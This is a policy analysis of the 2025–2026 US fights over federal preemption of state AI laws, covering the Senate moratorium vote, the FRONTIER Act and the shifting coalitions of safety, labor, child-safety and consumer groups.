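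Common Sense Media and Encode focused their campaign on children. Common Sense Media (2025) announced their first letter two days after Demand Progress sent its own. By 30 June the campaign had grown to include conservative organizations such as the Institute for Family Studies and the Center for Arizona Policy, along with anti-trafficking groups and parents who had lost children. The Future of Life Institute also signed that letter.

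PauseAI, ControlAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for AI Safety are on neither the 25 June list nor the 30 June list. It is very unlikely that any of them favored the moratorium. The organizers may not have approached them, or may have thought that a group calling for a halt to AI would be out of place in an appeal to Republican senators.

Those senators' votes mattered most because nearly all 47 Democrats already opposed the moratorium. The letter from state legislators was well suited to persuading them, since its signers included 130 Republicans, along with 129 Democrats and one independent, and came from all fifty states, according to MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*. Americans for Responsible Innovation also collected over 25,000 petitions from voters and held a press conference for Republican state lawmakers on 26 June,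 MacKenzie reported. At an online session that week, Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had worked at Google for five years, said that a decade is "a lifetime in technology," according to Pluribus News.

The governors' letter put more pressure on Republicans than a petition could. Its signers praised the budget bill and Trump's plans for AI but wrote that they could not support "a provision that takes away states' powers to protect our citizens" (quoted in Woolf, *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*). One signer was Bill Lee of Tennessee, whose state had passed the ELVIS Act to protect artists' voices from misuse by AI. Tennessee senator Marsha Blackburn was the moratorium's loudest Republican critic.

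### The compromise

Blackburn had already written to John Thune, the Senate majority leader, asking him to remove the moratorium. Rand Paul of Kentucky and Josh Hawley of Missouri reportedly signed her letter. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported on 27 June that senators of both parties were discussing an amendment to strike the provision. If every Democrat voted for it, the amendment would need four Republican votes to reach 51.

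On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn made a deal with Cruz instead. The moratorium would last five years, and states could keep laws on "child online safety, child sexual abuse material, [and] rights of publicity", as R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* quoted the text. Rights of publicity give people control over the commercial use of their name, face or voice. Blackburn agreed partly because she thought Cruz would then help her Kids Online Safety Act through his committee, according to Politico's reporting in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*

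Arnold and Bullock published *The AI Moratorium* (2025), an analysis of the new text, at 9:55 that evening. It concluded that the new text would probably not protect the laws Blackburn wanted to save. A law on the exempt list stayed exempt only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI, and AI companies bear nearly all of its cost, so its burden on AI is disproportionate almost by definition.

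The argument depended partly on whether the condition about burdens applied to every exempt category or only to the last one listed, common law, which is the body of rules that judges develop case by case. If it applied only to common law, the ELVIS Act was safe. But a comma separated the condition from the whole list, which suggested that it applied to every category. Common law is also so general that it would be odd to include a condition just to keep it from singling out AI.

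If Tennessee sued a company for selling a copy of a singer's voice, the company could argue that the moratorium blocked the case because the ELVIS Act burdened AI disproportionately. Arnold and Bullock thought that companies could probably also sue to stop enforcement. Even if Tennessee eventually won, it might spend years in court establishing that its law still applied.

They also found that the compromise was harsher than earlier drafts in one respect. Those drafts had exempted generally applicable laws outright, but the compromise required these laws to pass the burden test too. As a result, the five-year version might have blocked a data protection law that the ten-year version would have exempted.

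R Street disagreed, arguing that the exemptions only clarified that the moratorium had never applied to general laws on civil rights, product recalls and deceptive practices. That may be what the drafters meant, but it doesn't answer the objection about laws written specifically for AI, which were the ones Blackburn had bargained for.

### Monday, 30 June

Advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders on Monday, according to Transformer. Over 130 organizations made the same case in plainer language in their letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats circulated in *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. The Electronic Privacy Information Center also attacked the burden test (EPIC, 2025).

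At eight that morning, Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer and activist, began a separate campaign by calling Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, and asking for the first hour of his show, *War Room*. Nguyen's article for The Verge, *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, reconstructs the day from interviews with both men. Bannon had thought the matter was settled. Davis told him that the compromise was "actually worse than the original", and they spent hours on air urging viewers to call their senators. Davis later claimed that 3,000 people had made 9,000 contacts.

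Bannon also called Blackburn and promised that his audience would support her if she withdrew. Around 6 p.m. he announced that she had withdrawn. She confirmed it in a statement two hours later, saying the provision "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". At 9 p.m. she filed an amendment to strike the moratorium, with Democrat Maria Cantwell as a cosponsor.

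Blackburn, Hawley and Paul gave the Democrats 50 votes, and Susan Collins of Maine then became the 51st. Cruz still hoped that Trump would endorse the moratorium during the night, which might have brought wavering Republicans back. AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban on State AI Laws* (2025) reports that Davis had been texting Trump to urge him to stay neutral, against what Davis described as heavy pressure from Cruz, the commerce secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House's AI adviser David Sacks. Trump had reportedly approved the compromise over the weekend, but he issued no statement and, according to Axios (2025), never took a specific public position on the ban.

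The Senate voted at about 4:30 in the morning, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025).

### Why 99 to 1 is misleading

A day before the vote, the moratorium seemed to have enough support to survive. Cruz voted to strike his own proposal, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had just announced his retirement, voted to keep it.

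Four Republicans had openly joined the Democrats by Monday night, and News From The States expected Jerry Moran of Kansas and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin to vote against the moratorium too. Kevin Cramer and Rick Scott had expressed concerns. Of the 52 Republicans who voted to remove the moratorium, these eight had known objections. Some of the other 44 may have had private doubts, but many had been ready to pass the moratorium as part of the budget bill.

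Once 51 senators opposed the moratorium, voting for it would have achieved nothing and given a senator's opponents something to use in the next election. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group that had supported the moratorium, described the near-unanimous vote as a way for everyone to save face. Chilson had an interest in making the defeat look smaller, but Cruz's vote supports his account.

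Opponents had worried that even if they won, Thune would restore the moratorium through a final "wraparound" amendment, which usually passes on party lines. The margin made that very awkward, because 52 Republicans had voted against the moratorium. Axios reported that advocates still began calling House Republicans at once to make sure the provision stayed out.

### How much of the case concerned catastrophe?

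Two letters against the moratorium said very little about catastrophic risks from AI. The Demand Progress letter of 25 June covered hiring, housing, health care, policing, sexualized chatbots and fake pornography. It mentioned "cyber attacks on critical infrastructure or the production of biological weapons" toward the end of a sentence about harms to renters and civil rights, and referred once to the industry's "unpredictable safety risks". The letter of 30 June, which two AI safety organizations helped lead, was about children, artists and the powers of states, and did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or extinction.

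Public officials had similar priorities. The attorneys general warned about explicit images, deceptive deepfakes, rent-setting algorithms and automated phone scams. State legislators wanted to keep their laws on consumer transparency and artists' rights, and to remain free to respond to later developments. The governors cited rules on copyright and on sexual images of real people.

Senate Democrats collected objections in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*. Encode objected on the grounds of deepfake pornography and fraud. Of the ten objections, only the one from Dario Amodei of Anthropic was based on how powerful AI might become. He had written in the New York Times that AI could change the world fundamentally within two years and that a ten-year ban was "far too blunt an instrument". Greene also objected on this basis,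 and she expressed the fear of losing control more bluntly than any safety organization did when she said that she would not vote for "the development of skynet and the rise of the machines".

This was partly tactical. Blackburn cared about children and musicians, so anyone trying to persuade her had reason to talk about them. But Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation already worked on present harms, so neither had to invent a concern.

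People with different arguments can also easily unite against a bill. The sponsors of SB 53 had to negotiate over every clause, because a provision that pleased one ally might drive away another. The moratorium's opponents all wanted one section deleted, so a musician and a biosecurity researcher could work together without either giving anything up.

### Who deserves the credit?

Transformer wrote that Blackburn might not have changed her mind without the campaigning and coalition-building of Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Institute for Law & AI. IAPP reported that the letter from 130 organizations, which warned about the burden test, seemed to have prompted her to ask Cruz for a change, and that she left the deal when he refused. Blackburn's own explanation is consistent with these accounts. According to News From The States, she called the language unacceptable because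 it did not let states protect children as fully as her Kids Online Safety Act would.

Republican staffers and conservative lobbyists gave Nguyen a different account, crediting the result entirely to Bannon and Davis. Van Beek, the lobbyist of a safety organization that had fought the moratorium, agreed. "It basically went down the way Mike Davis and Steve Bannon describe," he said. He might have been expected to claim some credit for his own side, but he would also need allies among the populists in later fights, which gave him a reason to praise them. Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had persuaded her.

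The order of events suggests that both campaigns mattered. The legal analysis appeared ten hours before Davis called Bannon, and one of its findings matches Davis's complaint that the compromise was worse than the original. Nguyen does not say where Davis got the idea, and Davis may have reached it by reading the text himself. Either way, the safety groups supplied a specific, checkable reason to abandon the deal, and it concerned the very laws Blackburn had tried to protect. Unlike a legal memo, Bannon and Davis could help assure a Republican senator that her voters would thank her for defying Cruz, and they could at least try to keep Trump quiet.

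A third explanation gives less credit to either. Center for American Progress (2025), a progressive think tank, blamed "serious drafting flaws and procedural issues", including Cruz's efforts to twist the proposal into a budget measure. Tying the moratorium to broadband money did backfire, because opponents could tell rural states that their internet funding was in danger. Cruz also lost Blackburn's support by refusing to give up the burden test. But the parliamentarian had let the provision through despite its awkward construction, and most Republicans seemed willing to vote for it. The flaws hurt the proposal because lawyers found them and organizers got the findings to senators within a day.

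After the reversal, IAPP reported that leaders of both commerce committees were frustrated with Blackburn, and that her children's safety bill and her NO FAKES Act, which covers unauthorized digital copies of people, were now much less likely to pass. By helping defeat the moratorium, children's groups may have set back a federal law that many of them wanted.

### Would a narrower ban have passed?

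Transformer doubted that the vote was much of a victory for AI safety. Blackburn had accepted the moratorium when she believed it spared laws on children and artists, and changed her mind only when she learned it might not. Transformer credited "anti-tech groups" with the defeat and thought a ban on laws that, like SB 1047, addressed only extreme risks would probably have passed.

Thierer, who had supported the moratorium, gave a similar explanation. He told AP that "the animus surrounding Big Tech" among Republicans was decisive.

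TechNet, a trade association whose members include OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had asked the Trump administration for a narrower ban, a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models that would last until there were national standards. This would not have affected the ELVIS Act or nearly any child safety law. Blackburn would have had little reason to fight it, and without her the amendment would have fallen one vote short of 51.

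Some Democrats might also have left the opposition if the moratorium had covered only a handful of laws about catastrophic risk. Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress had opposed SB 1047 the year before. A political consultant who advised the moratorium's opponents told Obsolete that the industry had made it harder for national Democrats to criticize any AI regulation by attacking all state laws at once, in a bill full of Trump's priorities. A narrower ban would have made it easier for them to side with the companies.

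Transformer is probably right that the Senate would have been less hostile to a narrower ban, but such a ban might still have failed, or passed and had little effect. Some Republicans objected to Congress overriding states on any subject, and others disliked any favor to large technology companies. A narrower ban would also have needed some connection to the budget. If Cruz had tied it to the same broadband grants, California and New York, the states most active on catastrophic risk, could have refused the money and kept their laws.

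When the state legislators published their letter in June, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said there was "room for a debate on preemption of a targeted set of state AI laws" if Congress also passed a federal framework. The Carnegie Endowment thought the Republican revolt might deter lawmakers from another attempt for a while. But Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in the week of the vote that he would look for another way to override state AI laws.

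## Did the alliance last once Congress offered federal rules in exchange?

The groups that defeated the moratorium in July 2025 could unite easily because Congress had offered them nothing in return for the state laws it wanted to block. Supporters of preemption failed again that December when they tried to add it to a defense bill, and President Trump then turned to an executive order. In June 2026, two House members proposed a draft that would have set federal safety rules for the most powerful AI models and, in exchange, barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI.

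### Why a trade can divide allies

Suppose a union and a group worried about catastrophic risk both opposed the moratorium, and Congress then considers a new bill. It would require independent auditors to check every frontier developer for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and would let the government halt a dangerous model. In exchange, states could not regulate AI development for three years.

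The safety group would give up laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which mostly require disclosure. It would gain auditors nationwide and a power, absent from both laws, to stop dangerous models. If the group expects such models within three years, it might well accept. The union would get auditors who look for weapons risks but not biased hiring software, and it could no longer ask a state to regulate how companies train that software. Because the deal would help the safety group and hurt the union, the safety group would have to consider whether it might need the union again.

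Supporters of the bill could avoid this conflict by narrowing the ban to the subjects that federal auditors cover. The union would then lose and gain little. Supporters could also make the federal rules a floor, so that neither group gave up anything. But AI companies want one national rulebook and would then have less reason to support the bill. In 2026, House negotiators moved from a broad ban to a narrow one and then toward a floor.

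### The defense bill and Executive Order 14365

By 17 November 2025, House Republican leaders were considering adding preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense policy bill, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025). Trump backed the effort the next day. Probably during this campaign, Demand Progress organized a letter in which more than 250 groups, including SAG-AFTRA, Mozilla and Friends of the Earth, opposed a ban on state AI laws.

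In early December, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise admitted that the defense bill was not the "best place" for preemption. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* argued that children's groups, populists such as Steve Bannon, safety advocates and leftists such as Bernie Sanders had stayed united because Republicans again offered no strong federal alternative. Transformer predicted that the industry would have to concede far more next time. As an early sign, it cited Nathan Leamer's endorsement of a federal framework that would have seemed too expansive six months earlier. Leamer runs a group financed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

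On 11 December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of the broadband program that Ted Cruz had used for his moratorium. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), objected that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The Federal Trade Commission later proposed a policy statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal regulation, and EPIC replied that the agency could not preempt state laws either.

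The administration could still influence states without winning in court. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act while lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department were pending, and EPIC said the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had opposed the moratorium, proposed HB 286, which would have made large frontier developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House used that word to describe the bill to the state's Senate majority leader. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Republican voters do not seem to have held the dispute against Fiefia, who beat a sitting state senator in a June primary with 69.5 percent of the vote.

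These moves gave safety groups no reason to leave the alliance. HB 286 was the kind of law they wanted, and the administration opposed it before Congress had a federal replacement to offer.

### The coalition for preemption

Supporters of preemption also organized. In January 2026, 43 organizations signed *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a letter to Congress led by Americans for Prosperity, a free-market campaign group. They included three technology trade associations, several anti-tax groups and 11 state or regional think tanks. Leamer signed for Build American AI. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who had both supported the 2025 moratorium, also signed.

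The signers argued that different state rules raise prices and hurt start-ups most, because they cannot absorb legal costs as easily as large firms. They also objected that a few states could set standards for the whole country. They wanted Congress to override "certain" state laws for a limited period while it wrote a national framework, and stressed that existing laws and federal agencies would remain in place.

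They did not name the state laws, say how long the override should last or propose any safety rules. Groups that generally oppose regulation could therefore agree easily, but a safety organization would have given up state laws in return for a promise that Congress would act later. No AI safety organization or union signed. The moratorium's opponents had been more varied, including both unions and social conservatives.

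The White House published its own legislative framework on 20 March, calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It proposed that states should not regulate AI development or penalize developers when other people break the law with their models, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States could still enforce generally applicable laws that protect children. The framework would therefore spare some of the laws that mattered most to children's groups but block the kind of liability that SB 1047 would have created. A children's group could have kept part of what it wanted and left the safety groups to oppose the framework alone. However, the exemption for general laws would not clearly protect a law written specifically for chatbots.

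### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released their 269-page draft on 4 June. It also covered worker training and cybersecurity, among other subjects. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks, much as SB 53 requires, and could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would also protect whistleblowers and create independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that would check developers' work.

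In return for federal rules, the draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them. Lori Trahan's office (2026) said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft would also override a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks. Trahan's office compared the arrangement to the Clean Air Act because state attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules and receive companies' confidential information.

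Consumer and labor groups opposed the draft. The Consumer Federation of America urged Congress neither to support nor to amend it, and wanted bills on privacy, AI scams, chatbot liability, surveillance pricing and data centers. The presidents of the teachers' and flight attendants' unions called the draft a "hard no" and "a giveaway to the AI industry", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

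The two safety groups that responded immediately also opposed the trade. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". He pointed out that state laws did far more for child safety and consumers. A group that cared only about catastrophe would have had no reason to mention those subjects, so Steinhauser was defending his partners' interests as well as his own.

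On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states also asked Congress to remove the freeze. They included 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent. Progressive groups in Massachusetts pressured Trahan the next day, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). She answered that her plan reshaped state power without removing it, since states would keep authority over discrimination, deception and consumer harm.

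### The June letter

Demand Progress organized the largest appeal against the draft, a letter of 18 June from more than 130 groups. Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* reproduces the letter and lists its signers. They mainly argued that nobody can separate the development of an AI model from its use. If a state forbade chatbots from explaining how to build a biological weapon, a company would comply mainly by training its model to refuse, so it could claim that the law regulates development and is void. Critics of a California bill on children's chatbots had already objected that companies would have to change how they trained their models to comply.

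A court might well reject such a claim, because the draft covered only laws that "specifically" regulate development. The signers probably exaggerated when they wrote that almost any rule about an AI's behavior could be struck down. But they also warned that a state attorney general with a small budget might never bring a case if it meant years of litigation, and this objection holds even if the state would eventually win. In 2025, lawyers had given Marsha Blackburn a similar warning about Tennessee's law on artists' voices.

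The signers called the draft's audits and enforcement powers "legitimate proposals" and wanted Congress to pass them without preemption. They wrote that Congress should leave state laws alone until it offered "far stronger protections" in each area it would take over. Stronger federal rules on catastrophic risk would not be enough for them if states lost the power to regulate chatbots and hiring.

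### How the FRONTIER Act differs from the draft

Obernolte and Trahan split up the draft, which as a single bill might have had to pass through eight House committees. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that 11 bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July. Obernolte and Trahan rewrote the safety provisions and introduced them separately on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the same six sponsors who had released the June draft.

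The FRONTIER Act does not include the three-year freeze, although people continued to connect the two. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported that in December Fiefia was still criticizing a three-year clause in the "Frontier AI Act". The FRONTIER Act would override fewer state laws than the freeze would have, but it has no expiry date. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency, outside audits or incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as the clause's targets, so the word "new" may give those existing laws little protection. States would keep generally applicable laws, rules for people and businesses that use AI, and protections for minors.

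The federal rules also became stronger. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. Large developers, defined as those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years, would need an independent audit every year. A company with $60 million in revenue that had spent $2 billion on its models would be exempt from most of SB 53's duties but subject to the federal rules.

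Very large developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would have to give a verification organization continuing access to their records. If the organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use, first for up to 45 days and then under renewable orders of 90 days. Companies would also have to report the theft of a model's weights even if the theft had not yet harmed anyone, which SB 53 does not require.

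Several safety experts were enthusiastic. Charlie Bullock, whose analysis had helped defeat the moratorium, called the bill "the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Nathan Calvin of Encode was more cautious, calling it "very much a step in the right direction" but saying important issues remained. Both comments come from *What They’re Saying*, a release from Lori Trahan's office, which had reason to choose favorable quotations. The release quotes no union or consumer group.

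Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, had opposed the June draft because it thought the preemption clause reached too far. After the sponsors narrowed the clause, the group called the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)", according to an *ICYMI* from Lori Trahan's office. This roughly matches the prediction from the hypothetical case, since a consumer group can accept preemption once it no longer covers the state laws the group needs.

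Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted further changes. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson objected that the bill would override state laws immediately, but the market in private verifiers would take years to set up. In the meantime, states could not strengthen their own audit rules, and the federal checks might not yet work. The group added that the bill had no channel for whistleblowers. Carson also noted that it let companies decide whether to release a risky model, although the government could stop them afterward. AVERI, a research institute that studies AI audits, praised the bill but shared his concern about the gap between state and federal rules.

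TechNet, the technology trade association, called the broader June draft a "constructive starting point" when it responded to the FRONTIER Act.

### Who signed the September letter?

On 16 September, after a summer of incidents involving AI agents, 20 organizations wrote to the Senate about its own plans for AI legislation. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, they asked for binding safety standards set by government, mandatory independent audits and a federal floor. They described the dangers of advanced AI as "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". The June signers had mentioned cyberattacks and biological weapons, but only among many other harms.

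The FRONTIER Act, which the signers did not mention, would not have fully met these demands. It would require independent audits and let the government set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, but companies would still make the initial decision to release a model. It would also prevent states from setting stricter rules in the areas where it overrides state law.

| Organizations | June letter to Congress | September letter to the Senate |
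|---|---|---|
| Alliance for Secure AI | Signed | Signed |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, FAR.AI, Future of Life Institute, Humans in Control, Secure AI Project | Did not sign | Signed |
| PauseAI, ControlAI | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Common Cause, Common Sense Media, Demand Progress Action, Design It For Us, Economic Security Project Action, Public Citizen, Tech Oversight Project | Signed | Signed |
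| CommonDefense.us, Consumer Reports, Institute for Family Studies, Issue One, Public Knowledge | Did not sign | Signed |
| Service Employees International Union, Communications Workers of America, American Federation of Teachers, ParentsTogether Action, Young People's Alliance | Signed | Did not sign |

The last row lists only a few of the many groups that signed in June but not in September. Eight organizations signed both letters, and the Alliance for Secure AI was the only safety organization among them.

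None of the seven safety groups in the second row seems to have explained its absence in June. They may not have been invited, but that is less likely for Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had both signed Demand Progress's letter against the moratorium a year earlier. The organizer and the basic complaint were the same both times, but Congress was now offering federal safety rules.

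The best explanation is that these groups wanted to improve the draft, while the June letter asked Congress to reject it. Obernolte had said he was releasing the text to collect comments before introducing a bill. Calvin's praise for the sponsors' engagement fits this, as does Public Knowledge's decision to criticize the draft while offering to work on it. Americans for Responsible Innovation seems a harder case because it was running advertisements against Trahan's plan, but those advertisements attacked the ban on state laws, which the group could oppose while negotiating over audits. There is less evidence about the other safety groups, so their reasons are uncertain.

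The unions' absence from the September letter is easier to understand. The letter dealt with the risks of the most advanced models and barely mentioned jobs, and its organizers may have sought only a few signers.

### A federal floor

In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December floor vote on a combined package. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan then began to revise the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes.

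On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a version with "floor preemption". Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explained that federal law would override weaker state rules but leave more protective ones in force. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Lau and colleagues wrote that the version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when companies use AI to help build its successors.

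A federal floor is easy to apply when state and federal rules differ only in strength. If federal law requires an audit every two years and a state requires one every year, the state's rule stays in force. It is harder to apply when a state's law is stricter about time but weaker about coverage. For example, federal law might give companies 15 days to report an incident and count the theft of a model, while a state gives them 72 hours but counts only incidents that hurt someone. Congress would have to decide whether the court or agency comparing the two should compare whole laws or individual clauses.

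With a federal floor, safety groups would no longer have to give up state laws to get federal ones, and consumer groups would lose little. The proposal is close to what signers of both letters had asked for. AI companies would gain less because they could still face several sets of state rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said at a panel on 1 December that the real question was whether the country would have "a harmonized national approach or not". Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Neither Butler nor Fiefia, who was also on the panel, expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

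### Have the groups split?

The groups had not split by early December 2026. There is no clear case of safety organizations campaigning for a preemption clause while their partners campaigned against it. Bullock came close by praising the FRONTIER Act, but he is a researcher at a think tank and also wanted changes. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, gave the bill the clearest endorsement of any group in either letter. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the bill's improvements but did not accept it as it stood.

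In June, Demand Progress gathered unions, artists and consumer groups to demand that Congress reject the draft, while Encode and others discussed changes with its sponsors. This may have been more effective than either approach alone, since broad opposition gave the sponsors a reason to narrow preemption and the negotiators could tell them which changes would help. But there is no sign that the groups planned to divide the work this way, and the sponsors themselves credit only the feedback they received. By September, many of the groups had come to support a federal floor, though the unions and arts groups that had signed in June did not join them in signing the second letter.

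The alliance has not yet faced a final vote on a bill that would preempt state laws in exchange for strong federal safety rules. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats in 2027, four short of the 60 that most bills need, and Trump can veto whatever Congress passes. So Trahan will probably need Republican votes to pass any new law, and Republicans may again demand stronger preemption in return.

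## Did common threats bring the groups together?

The broadest alliances formed when Congress threatened to override state AI laws. This fits the idea that groups with different aims join forces when someone endangers something they all want. If common threats cause these alliances, the alliances should form soon after a threat appears, include groups that seldom work together, and fade once the threat has passed.

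### Evidence from other movements

*Coalition Work in the Pro-Choice Movement* (Staggenborg, 1986) found that American groups defending access to abortion worked together when they stood to lose something, for example when Medicaid, the public health insurance program for poor people, might stop paying for abortions. *Social movement coalitions* (Van Dyke and Amos, 2017), a research review, offers a possible explanation. Groups in the same movement often compete for money, but supporters give more when they fear a loss, so the groups compete less and can spare resources for joint work.

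The prospect of winning also brings in donations, and the groups Staggenborg studied also cooperated when states loosened their anti-abortion laws. Showing that threats brought AI groups together therefore requires evidence that they cooperated faster or more widely under threat than when they saw an opportunity.

Van Dyke (2003), in *Crossing movement boundaries*, analyzed 2,644 protest events at American colleges between 1930 and 1990 to find out when student groups protested together. Local threats tended to unite groups from the same movement, such as two peace groups. Larger threats, which affected several constituencies at once, tended to unite groups from different movements, such as a peace group and a women's group. Organizations with many causes, such as Students for a Democratic Society, also helped form broad alliances.

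The 2025 moratorium was a large threat in Van Dyke's sense, because it endangered state laws on rents, hiring, deepfakes and artists' voices all at once. A ban limited to laws on catastrophic risk would have been closer to a local threat, and her findings suggest that mainly safety groups would have fought it. But Van Dyke studied student groups, which can join an afternoon's protest with little effort. Joining a protest is more like signing a letter than sponsoring a bill, so her results apply better to the letters.

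### Threats and opportunities since 2023

Almost any campaign can be described as a response to some threat, so it helps to separate three kinds: the possible danger of AI itself, a hostile measure due for a vote on a known date, and a rich opponent who may spend money against a group's allies for years. A willing legislator such as Scott Wiener is an opportunity rather than a threat, because he offers groups something new to gain.

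| Case | Threat or opportunity | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Danger from AI, with no deadline | Over 350 individuals at launch |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Opportunity, then the risk of a veto | 38 supporters besides the sponsors in April; actors, unions and women's groups by September |
| Moratorium, 2025 | Hostile measure with a deadline | Over 140 organizations five days after the committee vote |
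| SB 53, 2025 | Opportunity | About 50 supporters besides the sponsors by September |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | Opportunity, then the governor's rewrite | Over 150 parents the day after Axios reported the rewrite |
| Preemption in the defense bill, 2025 | Hostile measure with a deadline | Over 250 organizations within days |
| Great American AI Act draft, 2026 | Hostile clause combined with an opportunity | Over 130 groups in two weeks, but few AI safety organizations |

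Researchers had worried about the danger from AI for years without signing anything together, so the danger alone cannot explain the timing of the 2023 statement. New models such as GPT-4 may have made the danger seem closer, and the Center for AI Safety gave researchers a text to sign.

Alliances formed fastest against the hostile measures. A House committee approved the moratorium on 14 May 2025. On 19 May, Demand Progress sent House leaders its first letter, whose signers wrote that on this provision "we are united". The Tech Oversight Project (2025) also quoted 40 state attorneys general and listed a letter from over 50 New York legislators in a roundup of the opposition dated the same day. Americans for Responsible Innovation, Accountable Tech and Public Citizen had organized a joint petition by 4 June (Axios, 2025).

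When House Republicans revived preemption that November, Demand Progress sent its letter a day after Trump backed the plan, according to its *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025). This second appeal had over 100 more signers than the first. However, Demand Progress already knew whom to ask, so the threat was not the only reason the groups came together quickly.

The alliance against preemption had no common organization or program between the two fights. It was an event coalition, which groups form for a single campaign. Such coalitions can be expected to fade when the threat does. Van Dyke and Amos describe an American antiwar coalition that dissolved after Democrats won the White House, because many members had seen Republican leaders as the source of the problem.

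Support for the state bills grew more slowly, but it widened when a veto or rewrite threatened them. Most of the unions, artists and women's groups backed SB 1047 only when Newsom was deciding whether to veto it. New York parents wrote to Hochul a day after news of her rewrite of the state's bill, although the organizers may have started preparing the letter earlier.

These comparisons favor the threat hypothesis, but they compare letters with legislation, and the moratorium must have drawn broader opposition partly because signing a letter is easier. The SB 53 campaign also shows that groups can cooperate closely without an emergency. Eight days after the Senate rejected the moratorium, Wiener announced his plan to expand the bill, and its three sponsors kept working together until September.

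### Leading the Future and Alex Bores

Safety groups gained a common opponent in August 2025. Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, the AI search company Perplexity and others launched the super PAC Leading the Future with more than $100 million, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. According to Woolf, pledges to two new super PACs totaled $200 million, including money from Meta. Peyton Hornberger of the Alliance for Secure AI told Woolf this was "a staggering amount of money for this kind of issue".

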